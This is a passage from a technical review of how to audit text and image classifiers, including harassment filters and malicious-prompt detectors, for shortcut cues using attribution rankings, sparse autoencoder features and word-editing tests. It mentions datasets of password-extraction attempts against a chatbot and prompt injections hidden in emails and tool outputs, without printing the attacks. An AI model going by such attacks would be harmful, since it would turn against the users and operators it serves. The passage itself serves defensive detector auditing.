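A test is more informative if it varies how often the planted cue appears in the training data, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, than if it uses a single frequency. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does this with a patch in images of dogs, ships and cars. The share of training images with the patch starts at 0%, which gives a clean model for comparison, and the attribution to the patch rises as the share grows. A method that responds to the classifier's reliance on the patch should show this rise, but if it merely responded to odd-looking patches, the score should already be high at 0%.

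Competition between features also matters after an audit, because a word that a filter doesn't use now may become a shortcut when the operator retrains the filter on data without the stronger cue.

### What the tests imply for class-weighted rankings

These three studies test the attributions that go into a class-weighted ranking, mostly one text or image at a time, but not the ranking itself. How far their results apply to the ranking depends on the kind of error.

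If a method misses a planted word at random, combining many texts can make up for it. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranked the planted token first in only 29% of the short review sentences that BERT classified. Suppose a planted word ranks first that often, while unimportant words rank first in 5% of the texts they occur in. With 120 texts for each word, the planted word would rank first about 35 times and an unimportant word about 6 times, so counting first places would easily identify the planted word.

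If an attribution method consistently scores the planted word too low, no weighting can correct the miss. Suppose "football" adds 0.30 to a filter's score in each of 120 posts, but the method assigns it only 0.01 each time. The square root of the sum is 1.1, and the homogeneity weight can't exceed 1, so the final score can't exceed 1.1. "Idiot", with a global importance of 7.2, would rank higher even with a weight of 0.16.

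Gradient length, the method that did best on BERT, is hard to combine with class weighting. It has no sign, and in a two-class filter it is the same for both classes, so it can't show whether a word raises or lowers a class's score. An auditor could use it to shortlist words, then find each word's direction with a signed method or by removing the word from some texts.

Using probabilities instead of raw scores did not change the results for gradient length in the tests of single texts, because it multiplies the gradient lengths of all words in a text by the same factor. That factor differs between texts, so the choice matters when an auditor combines them. With probabilities, a word in a post that the filter blocks with 99% confidence would get about 1/25 of the weight it would get in a borderline post, so raw scores are the better choice here too.

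The choice of test texts can determine whether class weighting appears to work. In the single-token test by Bastings and colleagues, the classifier follows the cue almost every time, so nearly all texts containing a given cue token get the same class. The token's importance is then concentrated in that class, so homogeneity weighting would almost automatically give it a weight close to 1.

The actor names would be much harder to find. At a frequency of 0.3%, GPT-2 still correctly labelled 54% of the positive reviews containing the "negative" actor's name. If the name's attribution was equally large in all of these reviews, homogeneity weighting would give the name a weight close to 0, even with perfect attributions, unless the auditor grouped the attributions by the class they push towards. A fair test of a class-weighted ranking therefore needs texts in which the planted word is present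 but doesn't always determine the predicted class.

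## Shortcuts spread across many words or features

Bastings, Eshuijs and their colleagues planted cues of one or two tokens, or at most a name. A shortcut can also be spread across many words, most simply as a set of interchangeable words. Some posts about self-harm call a crisis line a "hotline", while others use "helpline", "lifeline" or the name of a charity, and a classifier can learn to treat these terms alike.

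A template spreads a cue across unrelated words. The Mosscap dataset in Fomin's benchmark consists of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. Every prompt is malicious and includes the same 36 words of instructions to the chatbot. A classifier could learn to recognise this dataset by "password", but also by "circumstances", "regardless" or the general shape of the instructions. Another dataset, LLMail, contains only malicious emails, all with a subject line followed by a body.

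Datasets also differ in subtler ways, such as typical length, punctuation and topic. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using a language model's internal activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A filter trained on the same activations could therefore use these differences, although this result doesn't establish that it does.

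Some cues exist only as a combination of features, like the ordered pairs of tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted. For example, the malicious prompts from one source might give the chatbot a character to play and also ask for numbered steps. If each feature is just as common in harmless prompts, but the two rarely occur together there, only the combination predicts the label well.

### How a shared cue falls down the ranking

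In the earlier example of homogeneity weighting, "hotline" had a total attribution of 9, all of it in posts about self-harm. It scored 3.00 and ranked above "kill" at 1.88. Suppose instead that nine words share these 9 units equally. Each word has a total of 1, whose square root is also 1, and a weight of 1 because all its influence is in one class. Each therefore scores 1.00 and ranks below "kill", although it is as specific to self-harm as "hotline" was. If only three words shared the 9 units, each would score 1.73, which is still below "kill". If the auditor adds up the nine words' attributions before taking the square root, the group scores 3.00.

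Rankings based on averages also become less reliable, but how much less depends on whether the words replace each other or occur together. The table uses a hypothetical set of 45 posts about self-harm, with a total attribution of 0.20 for the cue in each post.

| Form of the cue | Posts with each word | Homogeneity score | Mean where present | Mean with 10 added to the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
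| One word | 45 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Nine interchangeable words, one per post | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Nine words that always occur together | 45 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Either set of nine, added up first | 45 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The plain mean gives each interchangeable word the same score as the single word. But the usual protections against rare words make interchangeable words harder to find. Adding 10 to the count cuts their score by more than half, and requiring a word to appear in at least 20 texts removes them. Words that always occur together score low under every rule, because each gets only part of the 0.20 in each post.

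Templates made of common words have a further disadvantage. The sentence "If you need help now please call this number" has nine words, all of which also appear in posts about other things. Suppose estimation error gives each of them a total absolute attribution of 1 in violent posts and 1 in allowed posts. Each word's influence then seems equal in all three classes, so its weight is 0. Adding up the nine words afterwards doesn't help, because the group's total is 9 in every class. The auditor has to add up the signed attributions within each post first, so that the errors partly cancel, or treat the whole sentence as one unit.

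### When any one of several words is enough

A classifier may also respond to several words redundantly, so that no single word affects the score while the others are present. Suppose a filter gives a text a score of 1 if it contains any of five words and 0 otherwise, and a text contains all five. Deleting any one word leaves the score at 1, but each word still has a Shapley value of one fifth. This is because, when the words are added in a random order, the first one raises the score from 0 to 1, the others add nothing, and each word is equally likely to be first.

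The same word has a Shapley value of 1 in a text that contains none of the other four, so its average over many texts depends on how often the others accompany it. LIME has a related problem. If its random copies keep each word with a probability of one half, all five words are missing from only 1 copy in 32, so very few copies show that the words matter.

Shapley values also can't distinguish this filter from one that needs all five words, although editing the text can. With the second filter, the last word added makes the whole difference, and each word again has a one in five chance of being last, so the scores are the same.

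| Rule | Shapley value of each word | Delete one word | Add one word to a neutral text | Delete all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the five is enough | 0.2 | no change | score rises by 1 | score falls by 1 |
| All five are necessary | 0.2 | score falls by 1 | no change | score falls by 1 |

An auditor therefore can't rule out a word as part of a shortcut just because deleting it changes nothing. This mistake is likely with the Mosscap instructions, because a filter that has learned to recognise them could probably still do so with one of the 36 words missing.

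Researchers have proposed several methods that could help with spread shortcuts, including adding up word scores by topic, ranking features inside the network instead of words, and checking which features depend on a single dataset. The evidence for these methods is indirect, because researchers tested them by measuring things like differences between two models, the effect of removing a feature, or accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. They did not compare the class-weighted rankings of the same cue planted as a single word and spread over many. The losses in the examples above follow from the formulas, but their size in real filters is uncertain.

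### Adding up scores by topic

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, turn a long list of word scores into a short list of topic scores. If g_w is the importance of word w over the whole dataset, and P(t | w) is the degree to which the word belongs to topic t, the topic's importance is

$$G_t = \sum_{w} P(t \mid w)\, g_w$$

The topics can come from a lexicon that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion. A word listed in four categories then contributes a quarter of its importance to each. The topics can also come from a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by the texts they occur in. To get class-specific scores, an auditor can compute the sums separately for each class and apply homogeneity weighting to topics instead of words. If all nine crisis-line words belong entirely to one topic, that topic scores 3.00, as in the earlier example.

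The main version of the method takes the absolute value of each attribution before adding them. In a variant, Havaldar and colleagues first add the signed attributions of a topic's words within each text, then take the absolute value of the total. The variant is better for finding spread shortcuts because random errors partly cancel. If nine words have no influence but each estimate is off by 0.05 in a random direction, their absolute values add to 0.45, while the absolute value of their signed total is typically about 0.15. If all nine words actually add 0.05, both versions give 0.45. As with single words, the auditor should also keep the sign of each text's total.

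Havaldar and colleagues used topics to compare two language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, after training both on the same data. When identifying five-star Yelp reviews, DistilRoBERTa relied more on descriptions of dining and GPT-2 more on negative words. The importance scores of the 30 topics add up to 1, and the models differed by about 0.012 on these topics. That is over a third of the average topic's importance of 0.033, but the paper doesn't report how much the scores would vary if the same model were trained twice. In a dataset of blogs, one of the topics on which the models differed most was named "xbubzx". If this string came from a few bloggers, it would be the kind of trace an auditor looks for, but the researchers don't investigate it.

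Topics may also hide a shortcut. Topic models group words that occur in the same texts, and crisis-line details occur in posts about self-harm. The model may therefore put "hotline" in a topic with "suicide" and "cutting", and that topic's importance to a self-harm filter would not look suspicious. A lexicon based on meaning avoids this, but is unlikely to have a category for crisis lines, let alone for email layout. The topic models in *TopEx* also leave out the 100 most frequent words in each dataset. This probably removes words like "what" and "how", which would make up much of a shortcut based on question form.

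An auditor can avoid some of these problems by defining groups around likely shortcuts, such as question words, greetings, email headers, or phrases repeated word for word in one source. This only works for cues that somebody has thought of.

### Ranking features inside the network

A language model's activations are another place to look for cues that have no fixed wording. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

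$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The W's and b's are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each position in z is a feature. Ideally, a single feature activates whenever a text gives crisis-line details, whatever the wording, so the shortcut appears once in the ranking. But Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClasSAE* that a concept can also be split over several features, mixed with other concepts, or missing from the list.

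Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted the sparse autoencoder to classifiers. Their method, ClassifSAE, makes two changes to the training. A simple classifier has to reproduce the original model's decisions from a small subset of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to put the relevant information there. A penalty also discourages features from being active in more than 10% of texts. Afterwards, each feature gets a score for each class:

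$$s_{jc} = \frac{\bar{z}_{jc}}{\bar{z}_j}$$

The score of feature j for class c is its average activation in texts of that class divided by its average activation over all texts. If a feature averages 0.6 in blocked posts and 0.1 in allowed posts, and the two classes are equally large, its scores are 1.71 for blocked posts and 0.29 for allowed posts. The program links each feature to the class for which it has the highest score.

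Le Bail and colleagues tested the method with seven language models on four datasets, one of which contained offensive tweets. They extracted 20 features each time and measured how often removing a feature changed the decision on a text where it was active. The table compares ClassifSAE with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with HI-Concept, a method that explicitly trains its features to have large effects. Results are averaged over the datasets, and the ranges cover the seven models.

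| Method | Decisions changed by removing one feature | Texts in which a feature is active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClassifSAE | 10–18% | 8–10% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2–16% | 18–45% |
| HI-Concept | 7–34% | 39–62% |

HI-Concept's features had the largest effects on six of the seven models, but they were active in about half of all texts, which makes it hard to tell what they represent. ClassifSAE's features were easier to interpret by this standard. Training ClassifSAE on a dataset of news articles took less than 15 minutes per model on one graphics processor.

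Another experiment, more relevant to spread shortcuts, used one model and the news articles. The researchers removed 25%, 50%, 70% and then all of the features linked to a class, and measured the loss of accuracy. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as more features were removed. With the ordinary sparse autoencoder, removing part of a group reduced accuracy less, but removing the whole group reduced it about as much as with ClassifSAE. Le Bail and colleagues attribute this to overlapping features that become active together. This resembles the example of the filter that needs only one of five words, where removing some of the words also makes the group look less important than it is.

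These experiments did not include a planted shortcut, and parts of the method could make shortcuts harder to find. If 40% of training texts share a template, a single feature for it would incur the penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder to divide the template among four or more features. The researchers also judge a feature's interpretability by whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. A feature that responds to the layout of an email would score poorly, because emails can be about anything.

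*ClasSAE* has a similar name but learns the links between features and classes during training instead of calculating them afterwards. A feature can belong to several classes, so an auditor could separate features that serve a single class from those that many classes share. The paper applies the method to numerical representations of photographs. Its mathematical analysis suggests that rare features could lose their links to all classes, which would be a problem for finding rare shortcuts, but its experiments did not show this happening.

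### Why an active feature may not matter

Class scores like those of ClassifSAE measure where a feature is active, not how it affects the decision. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show how much the two can differ in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. In one example, a language model completes a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that ranked first on an activation-based score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

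They compared two ways of predicting what happens when a feature is removed. The first fits a linear model to the activations and outputs observed on ordinary prompts. The second uses the gradient. If feature j has activation z_j and adds to the network's activations in the direction d_j, removing it changes the output F by approximately

$$-z_j\, d_j^{\top}\nabla F$$

Across four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where it changed. The linear model did so in only 17% to 35%. The comparison puts the linear model at some disadvantage because it used only the last position in the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for many features that were active only earlier, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. But an auditor who checks only the last position would make the same mistake.

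Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten features per task and removed them on prompts not used in the selection. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task, and larger average effects than sets chosen by the difference between class averages in most combinations. The comparison with class averages matters most here because ClassifSAE's class scores use the same kind of information. It makes sense to calculate an attribution for each feature in each text first, then apply class-specific weighting to the attributions instead of the raw activations.

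The figures come from tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic, so they may be different for moderation. The gradient also misses redundant features. When any one of five features is enough to get a post blocked and all five are strongly active, each gradient is close to zero, and so is their sum, even though removing all five features would reverse the decision.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

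Fomin looks for shortcuts in a linear classifier that detects malicious prompts from sparse autoencoder features by retraining it without one source of training data at a time. The classifier multiplies each feature's activation z_j by a coefficient w_j and adds up the results, so w_j z_j is exactly what the feature contributes to the raw score. The gap between activity and influence that Guo and colleagues describe therefore doesn't arise at this last step.

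He trains the classifier once on all 18 datasets and then once more without each of them. The retention of feature j is the smallest fraction of its coefficient that survives:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here w_j^(−i) is the coefficient after training without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0. If the coefficient stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when most of the datasets are left out one at a time, but drops to 0.4 without Mosscap, the feature's retention is 0.2. Negative retention means that leaving out some dataset reversed the direction of the feature's effect. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5.

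By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts in a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were shortcuts in one built on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. For the Llama classifier, it falls to 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 28 at 0.7. The finding that a considerable share of the features depend on one dataset is more reliable than any exact count.

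Six of the 14 shortcut features in the Llama classifier were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so they would have looked like good evidence of malice. The other eight did not separate the classes well. This division depends on the cutoff, since only one of the 14 was active at least twice as often in malicious prompts. One of the six kept 3% of its coefficient when a single dataset was missing.

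Fomin compared the two classes by calculating the difference between each feature's average SHAP contribution in malicious prompts and in harmless ones. The average difference was 1.08 for stable features and 0.32 for shortcuts, so ranking features by this difference would tend to put stable ones first, much as ranking words puts insults near the top. However, the two groups overlap considerably. If both were normally distributed, the reported effect size of 0.50 would mean that a random shortcut outranks a random stable feature about 36% of the time.

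The groups differed more in how evenly their features were active across the malicious datasets, with an effect size of 1.10. This result is partly circular, because retention also measures dependence on particular datasets. But it suggests that an auditor who knows the source of each text could usefully add to a word ranking by calculating the entropy of each word's influence over the sources as well as over the classes. A word that pushes towards blocking in texts from eight sources is less suspicious than one that does so in texts from only one.

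Retention has two weaknesses. Suppose two malicious datasets use the same email layout. If the classifier is trained without one of them, it still learns from the other that the layout means malice, so the coefficient hardly changes and the shortcut looks stable. Something similar seems to happen with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests whose activations are much alike. A detector that used the raw activations classified 71.1% of their prompts correctly when each was left out separately, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. Auditors should therefore leave out similar datasets as a group. Retention can also make a legitimate feature look like a shortcut when another feature carries nearly the same information. A change in the training data can shift weight from one to the other, so the legitimate feature may lose most of its coefficient although the classifier's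 behaviour barely changes.

Removing all 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier lowered its average AUC on unfamiliar datasets with both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features compensate, and he doesn't claim that the 14 features caused the classifier's poor performance on new datasets. They may instead have mattered little to begin with. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it removed only features that the retention test had flagged.

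He also tried removing traces of the datasets more broadly, by taking the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's source out of the raw activations. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some of the information that identifies an attack. An auditor who finds a group of features that reveals the source can't assume that the whole group is a shortcut.

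To explain single decisions, Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution, z_j w_j, by its retention, r_j, which moves unstable features down the list. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but he didn't test whether people find the new lists more useful. Someone looking for shortcuts would want to move unstable features up, for instance by multiplying by 1 − r_j, with r_j capped at 1. Both versions require the training data, a record of where each text came from, and the ability to retrain the classifier, so they are practical for a filter's operator but usually impossible for an outsider.

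### Diffuse cues in images

Image researchers face a similar problem with cues such as a patient's sex, which may affect large parts of an X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces OSCAR, a test that compares whole rankings of image regions instead of looking for one conspicuous region. The rankings come from the classifier under test, a second classifier trained on data in which the suspected cue doesn't predict the label, and a third trained to recognise the cue. If the tested classifier's ranking resembles the third's more than its similarity to the second would explain, it may be relying on the cue. Many small shifts in the ranking can add up to a high correlation even if no region reaches the top.

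With strongly biased training data, this correlation was 0.96 for a classifier of hair colour in photographs of faces and 0.90 for a classifier of chest X-rays. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation became negative for the faces and approached zero for the X-rays. They interpret this as a sign that the cue was localised in the faces and diffuse in the X-rays, but caution that the networks may not follow such human explanations. Words don't have fixed positions as pixels in aligned images do, so an auditor could instead compare the filter's topic rankings with those of a classifier trained to recognise the source of a text. The image results don't guarantee that this would work.

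*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite mistake, in which one shortcut looks like several. If a filter relies on the layout of emails, anything that often accompanies that layout, such as office vocabulary, may also seem important when tested alone. The method calculates how much of the variation in a network's activations each suspected concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct label. When concepts overlap, it credits the strongest one.

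In simulated images with known correct answers, ICON's error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. The researchers also added a picture of a microscope lens to some images of skin cancer. For a network trained on images without the lens, ICON estimated the lens's importance at below 1% in the last two layers. A standard method that tests one concept at a time estimated it at as much as 12%, because the lens was correlated with cancer in the images used for the audit.

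ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. This is valuable for spread shortcuts because a large remainder may mean that the list is incomplete. But it may also mean that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture, and the remainder doesn't show which concepts are missing.

### Testing groups on other texts

Grouping words makes weak cues easier to find, but it also makes false positives more likely. Suppose that none of 10,000 words affects a filter, but estimation error gives each one a class difference that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 50 words with the highest values will average about 0.029, so their combined influence will seem to be more than 1.4. The errors don't cancel because the auditor picked words whose errors were all positive. On new texts, the errors are independent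 of that choice, so the group's expected influence is zero.

If an auditor tries many ways of grouping words and reports the best, that grouping may have passed by chance. If each of 40 useless groupings has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. The auditor should therefore decide which words belong in each group, whether the group should raise or lower the classifier's score, and how large an effect would count, before testing the groups on texts that weren't used to choose them. Guo and colleagues used one set of 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure the effects.

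A random split isn't enough if copies of the same post end up in both parts, because errors from the first part then recur in the second. Fomin found that 10.5% of his benchmark consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all harmless prompts. Posts by one prolific author cause a milder form of this problem. Keeping all copies of a text, and all texts by one author, on the same side of the split prevents this.

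Whether the second set should come from the same sources depends on what the auditor wants to know. New texts from the same source contain the same template, so the auditor can use them to confirm that the filter responds to it. Texts from other sources may not contain the template, and the auditor may have to insert it. If other sources do contain it, the auditor can use correctly labelled texts from them to check whether the template still accompanies harm. If the template is a shortcut, the filter should respond to it in the new texts too, but the template's link to the correct label should weaken or disappear when the source changes.

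## Checking whether a class-specific word is a shortcut

A class-specific ranking for a harassment filter might put "idiot", "disgusting", "football" and "announcer" together near the top. Their scores don't show which are shortcuts. To find out, an auditor has to check whether a word correlates with the label in the data, whether the filter relies on it, and whether relying on it would cause errors on other data. The table gives possible answers for an imaginary filter.

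| Word | Goes along with "harassment" in the data | Filter relies on it | Misleads on other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "idiot" | yes | yes | seldom |
| "disgusting" | yes | yes | in posts that object to abuse |
| "football" | yes | yes | yes |
| "announcer" | yes | no | no, because the filter ignores it |

"Football" is a shortcut. "Disgusting" is legitimate evidence, but the filter may give it too much weight. "Announcer" is in the ranking only because of an attribution error, like the false alarms in the tests with planted keywords.

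### Counting words and labels

The link with the label is the easiest to test, because it takes only counts. Ravuru and Srivastava first use a language model to read batches of training texts, without their labels, and propose surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for the words "idiot" or "stupid". For CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it proposed 1,695 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 223. An auditor who already has a ranking can skip the language model and write such a rule for each candidate word.

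For each pattern and label, a program counts how many texts have both, either one or neither. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a link at least this strong if the two were unrelated. With 223 patterns and two labels there are 446 tests, so about 22 would pass at the 5% level by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m probabilities from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

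$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts the k results with the smallest p-values, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to at most α. With 446 tests and α = 0.05, a result accepted on its own needs a p-value below about 0.0001, but if 50 results pass together, the limit for the weakest is 0.0056.

Patterns that pass must pass again on texts set aside for this second test. The program then drops patterns that predict the label too weakly. It also drops those that occur in too large a share of the texts with the label, since these are assumed to be part of the label's definition. This upper limit is optional, and an auditor of a guard model should leave it out. It would remove a template that occurs in every malicious prompt, which may be the worst shortcut in the data.

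A word that fails the count can still be a problem, because the filter may have learned to associate it with harm from the much larger set of text on which its developers first trained the network. The auditor usually can't count words in that text.

### Why an attribution does not prove reliance

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, inferring from a word's high attribution that the filter relies on it can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. The linearity property means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients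 and Shapley values have both properties.

Models with one feature are enough to show the problem. Suppose three models all give a score of 0 when the feature is at its baseline of 0, and 0.6 when it is at its actual value of 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.6 for all three.

| Model | Attribution | Score after lowering the feature from 1 to 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
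| Reaches 0.6 at a value of 0.5, then stays flat | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Reaches 0.9 at a value of 0.5, then falls steadily to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The same attribution is compatible with a fall in the score, no change and a rise. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution, some model has both. It follows that any rule for detecting reliance from the attribution alone satisfies

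$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule flags a feature the model responds to, and specificity is the chance that it doesn't flag a feature the model ignores, both for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does as well as the limit allows.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

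Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous inputs and state that the proof would carry over to discrete inputs that take more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word. It comes closer to covering an auditor's replacement of "football" with one of thousands of other words. But attributions can also fail to predict the effect of a deletion when words interact, as with the filters that need any one of five words or all five.

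The limit also concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may rarely produce such models. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attributions revealed which features affected the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets contained text, and single pixels are a harsh test because changing one rarely affects the output. Experiments with planted keywords have shown that attributions can find influential words in some text classifiers. Attributions are therefore a sensible way to choose candidate words, but they are weak evidence of whether a candidate is a shortcut.

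Running the model on changed inputs escapes the theorem, because the auditor measures the behaviour in question and doesn't have to infer it from a summary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough for a single feature. If the model's score can't change faster than a rate L, the feature moves within a distance δ, and only changes of at least ε matter, then n random trials never flag a feature the model ignores and catch one that matters with a probability of

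$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

When 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 trials give a 90% chance. The number of trials grows very quickly when features can act together, reaching roughly 20,000 in one example with ten features. Deleting a single word is much easier to test, since one run shows how a filter scores a given post without "football". That result is certain only for that post, so the auditor needs to repeat the edit on a sample of posts.

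### Editing the word out

Before editing any texts, Ravuru and Srivastava run a rough screen on existing ones. For "football", the screen would compare how often the filter blocks harmless posts with the word and harmless posts without it. If the filter blocks 40 of 200 posts with the word and 50 of 1,000 without it, the rates are 20% and 5%, a difference far too large to be chance. The word may still not be the cause, because posts about football may also be more heated. All the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava selected passed this screen, but several failed the later test on edited texts.

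The language model GPT-4o edits each text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A program then runs the pattern's code to confirm that the pattern is gone. A second language model, from a different developer, checks that the meaning is unchanged and sends failed attempts back with comments. The effect on one text is the probability of the suspected label after the edit minus the probability before it. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is significant in a paired t-test.

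On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later network of the same general design, relied on six. Both classifiers had the same training data, so counting words in it could not have revealed the difference. One pattern failed the test on both networks even though it had the strongest link with its label (an odds ratio of 10). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link doesn't guarantee reliance, but the test probably had too few texts to detect the effect. The pattern occurs in only 1% of the sentence pairs with its label, and the average fall they report for it, 7.4 points, is close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed.

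On CivilComments, both networks relied on all ten patterns. The table shows how far the probability of "toxic" fell for six of them.

| Pattern removed | Fall for BERT (points) | Fall for RoBERTa (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
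| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

Insults had the largest effect, which is what a moderator would want. The size of the effect therefore can't separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence, and the test would flag insults as the worst shortcuts. Strong evidence can also keep shortcuts off a list of top-ranked words. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their statistical association with toxicity, the top ten were all insults, and none of the group names appeared.

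They also tried film reviews as a control. Words such as "excellent" and "crap" had strong links with the labels, but the classifiers relied on none of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test, and the average change was below 1 point. A sentiment classifier must still use words of praise and blame, but the edits had to keep the reviewer's opinion, so the new version presumably expressed it in other words that the classifier could classify equally well. Replacing "idiot" with "fool" would likewise test whether a filter depends on one particular insult. To learn whether insults matter at all, the auditor has to remove the insult and accept that the correct label may change.

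### Deleting words as a test of explanations

Deleting words takes less work than rewriting text. Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) used deletion in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* to test whether explanations identify words that matter to a classifier. They worked with 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive, and deleted the words that each explanation method identified as important. The table shows the results for XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees. F1 combines precision and recall into one measure of accuracy.

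| Words deleted | F1 | Words deleted per comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 0 |
| Chosen by SHAP | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Chosen by LIME | 0.51 | 4.2 |
| Marked by people as the reason for the label | 0.52 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.61 | 4.2 |
| Random, except those people had marked | 0.64 | 3.8 |

Deleting the words selected by SHAP reduced the classifier's performance more than deleting the same number of random words, so SHAP found words the classifier used. It also reduced performance more than deleting the words people had marked, even though people had marked more words. This is consistent with the classifier relying partly on words a person wouldn't consider evidence.

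Deleting four random words caused about half the loss that deleting SHAP's selected words did, because the comments average only 12 to 15 words and losing four damages any comment. For another classifier, a random forest, F1 fell to 0.40, but SHAP had selected almost 12 words per comment, so deleting them left very little text.

The measure has another flaw for finding shortcuts, because Carvalho and colleagues compared the classifier's new decisions with the old labels. In their example, deleting "repulsive" turns "They are repulsive human beings" into "They are human beings". A classifier that now calls the comment inoffensive is right, but the measure counts this as an error. The researchers also counted comments with too few words left as inoffensive, which lowers the score whenever the original was labelled offensive. A large fall in F1 therefore shows that the deleted words influenced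 the classifier, but the fall would be just as large for a classifier that relied only on real insults.

### Whether the word misleads on other data

If the auditor has labelled texts from another source, the simplest check is to compare how often texts containing the word are harmful with how often the filter blocks them. Suppose another platform supplies 200 posts that contain "football". Six of them (3%) are harassment, but the filter blocks 50 (25%). Among posts without the word, 3% are harassment and the filter blocks 4%. The word does not help predict harassment on this platform, but the filter treats it as if it did. Fomin's test of leaving out one dataset at a time addresses the same problem by retraining the classifier.

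In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2022), Wang, Sridhar and colleagues tried to automate this step for product, restaurant and film reviews.

1. Score each word by the attention that a BERT classifier pays to it, averaged over many texts, with a penalty for rare words.
2. Apply the same classifier to a second dataset, rescale the scores in both datasets to run from 0 to 1, and subtract. Words that matter much more in the original dataset move to the top.
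3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms or related terms, and drop the word if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes.

The last step replaces words with synonyms because comparing datasets doesn't rule out genuine words such as "delicious". That word is good evidence in restaurant reviews but looks like a shortcut because it rarely occurs in film reviews. The researchers expect a classifier to treat a genuine word and its synonyms alike. In one kitchen review, by contrast, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

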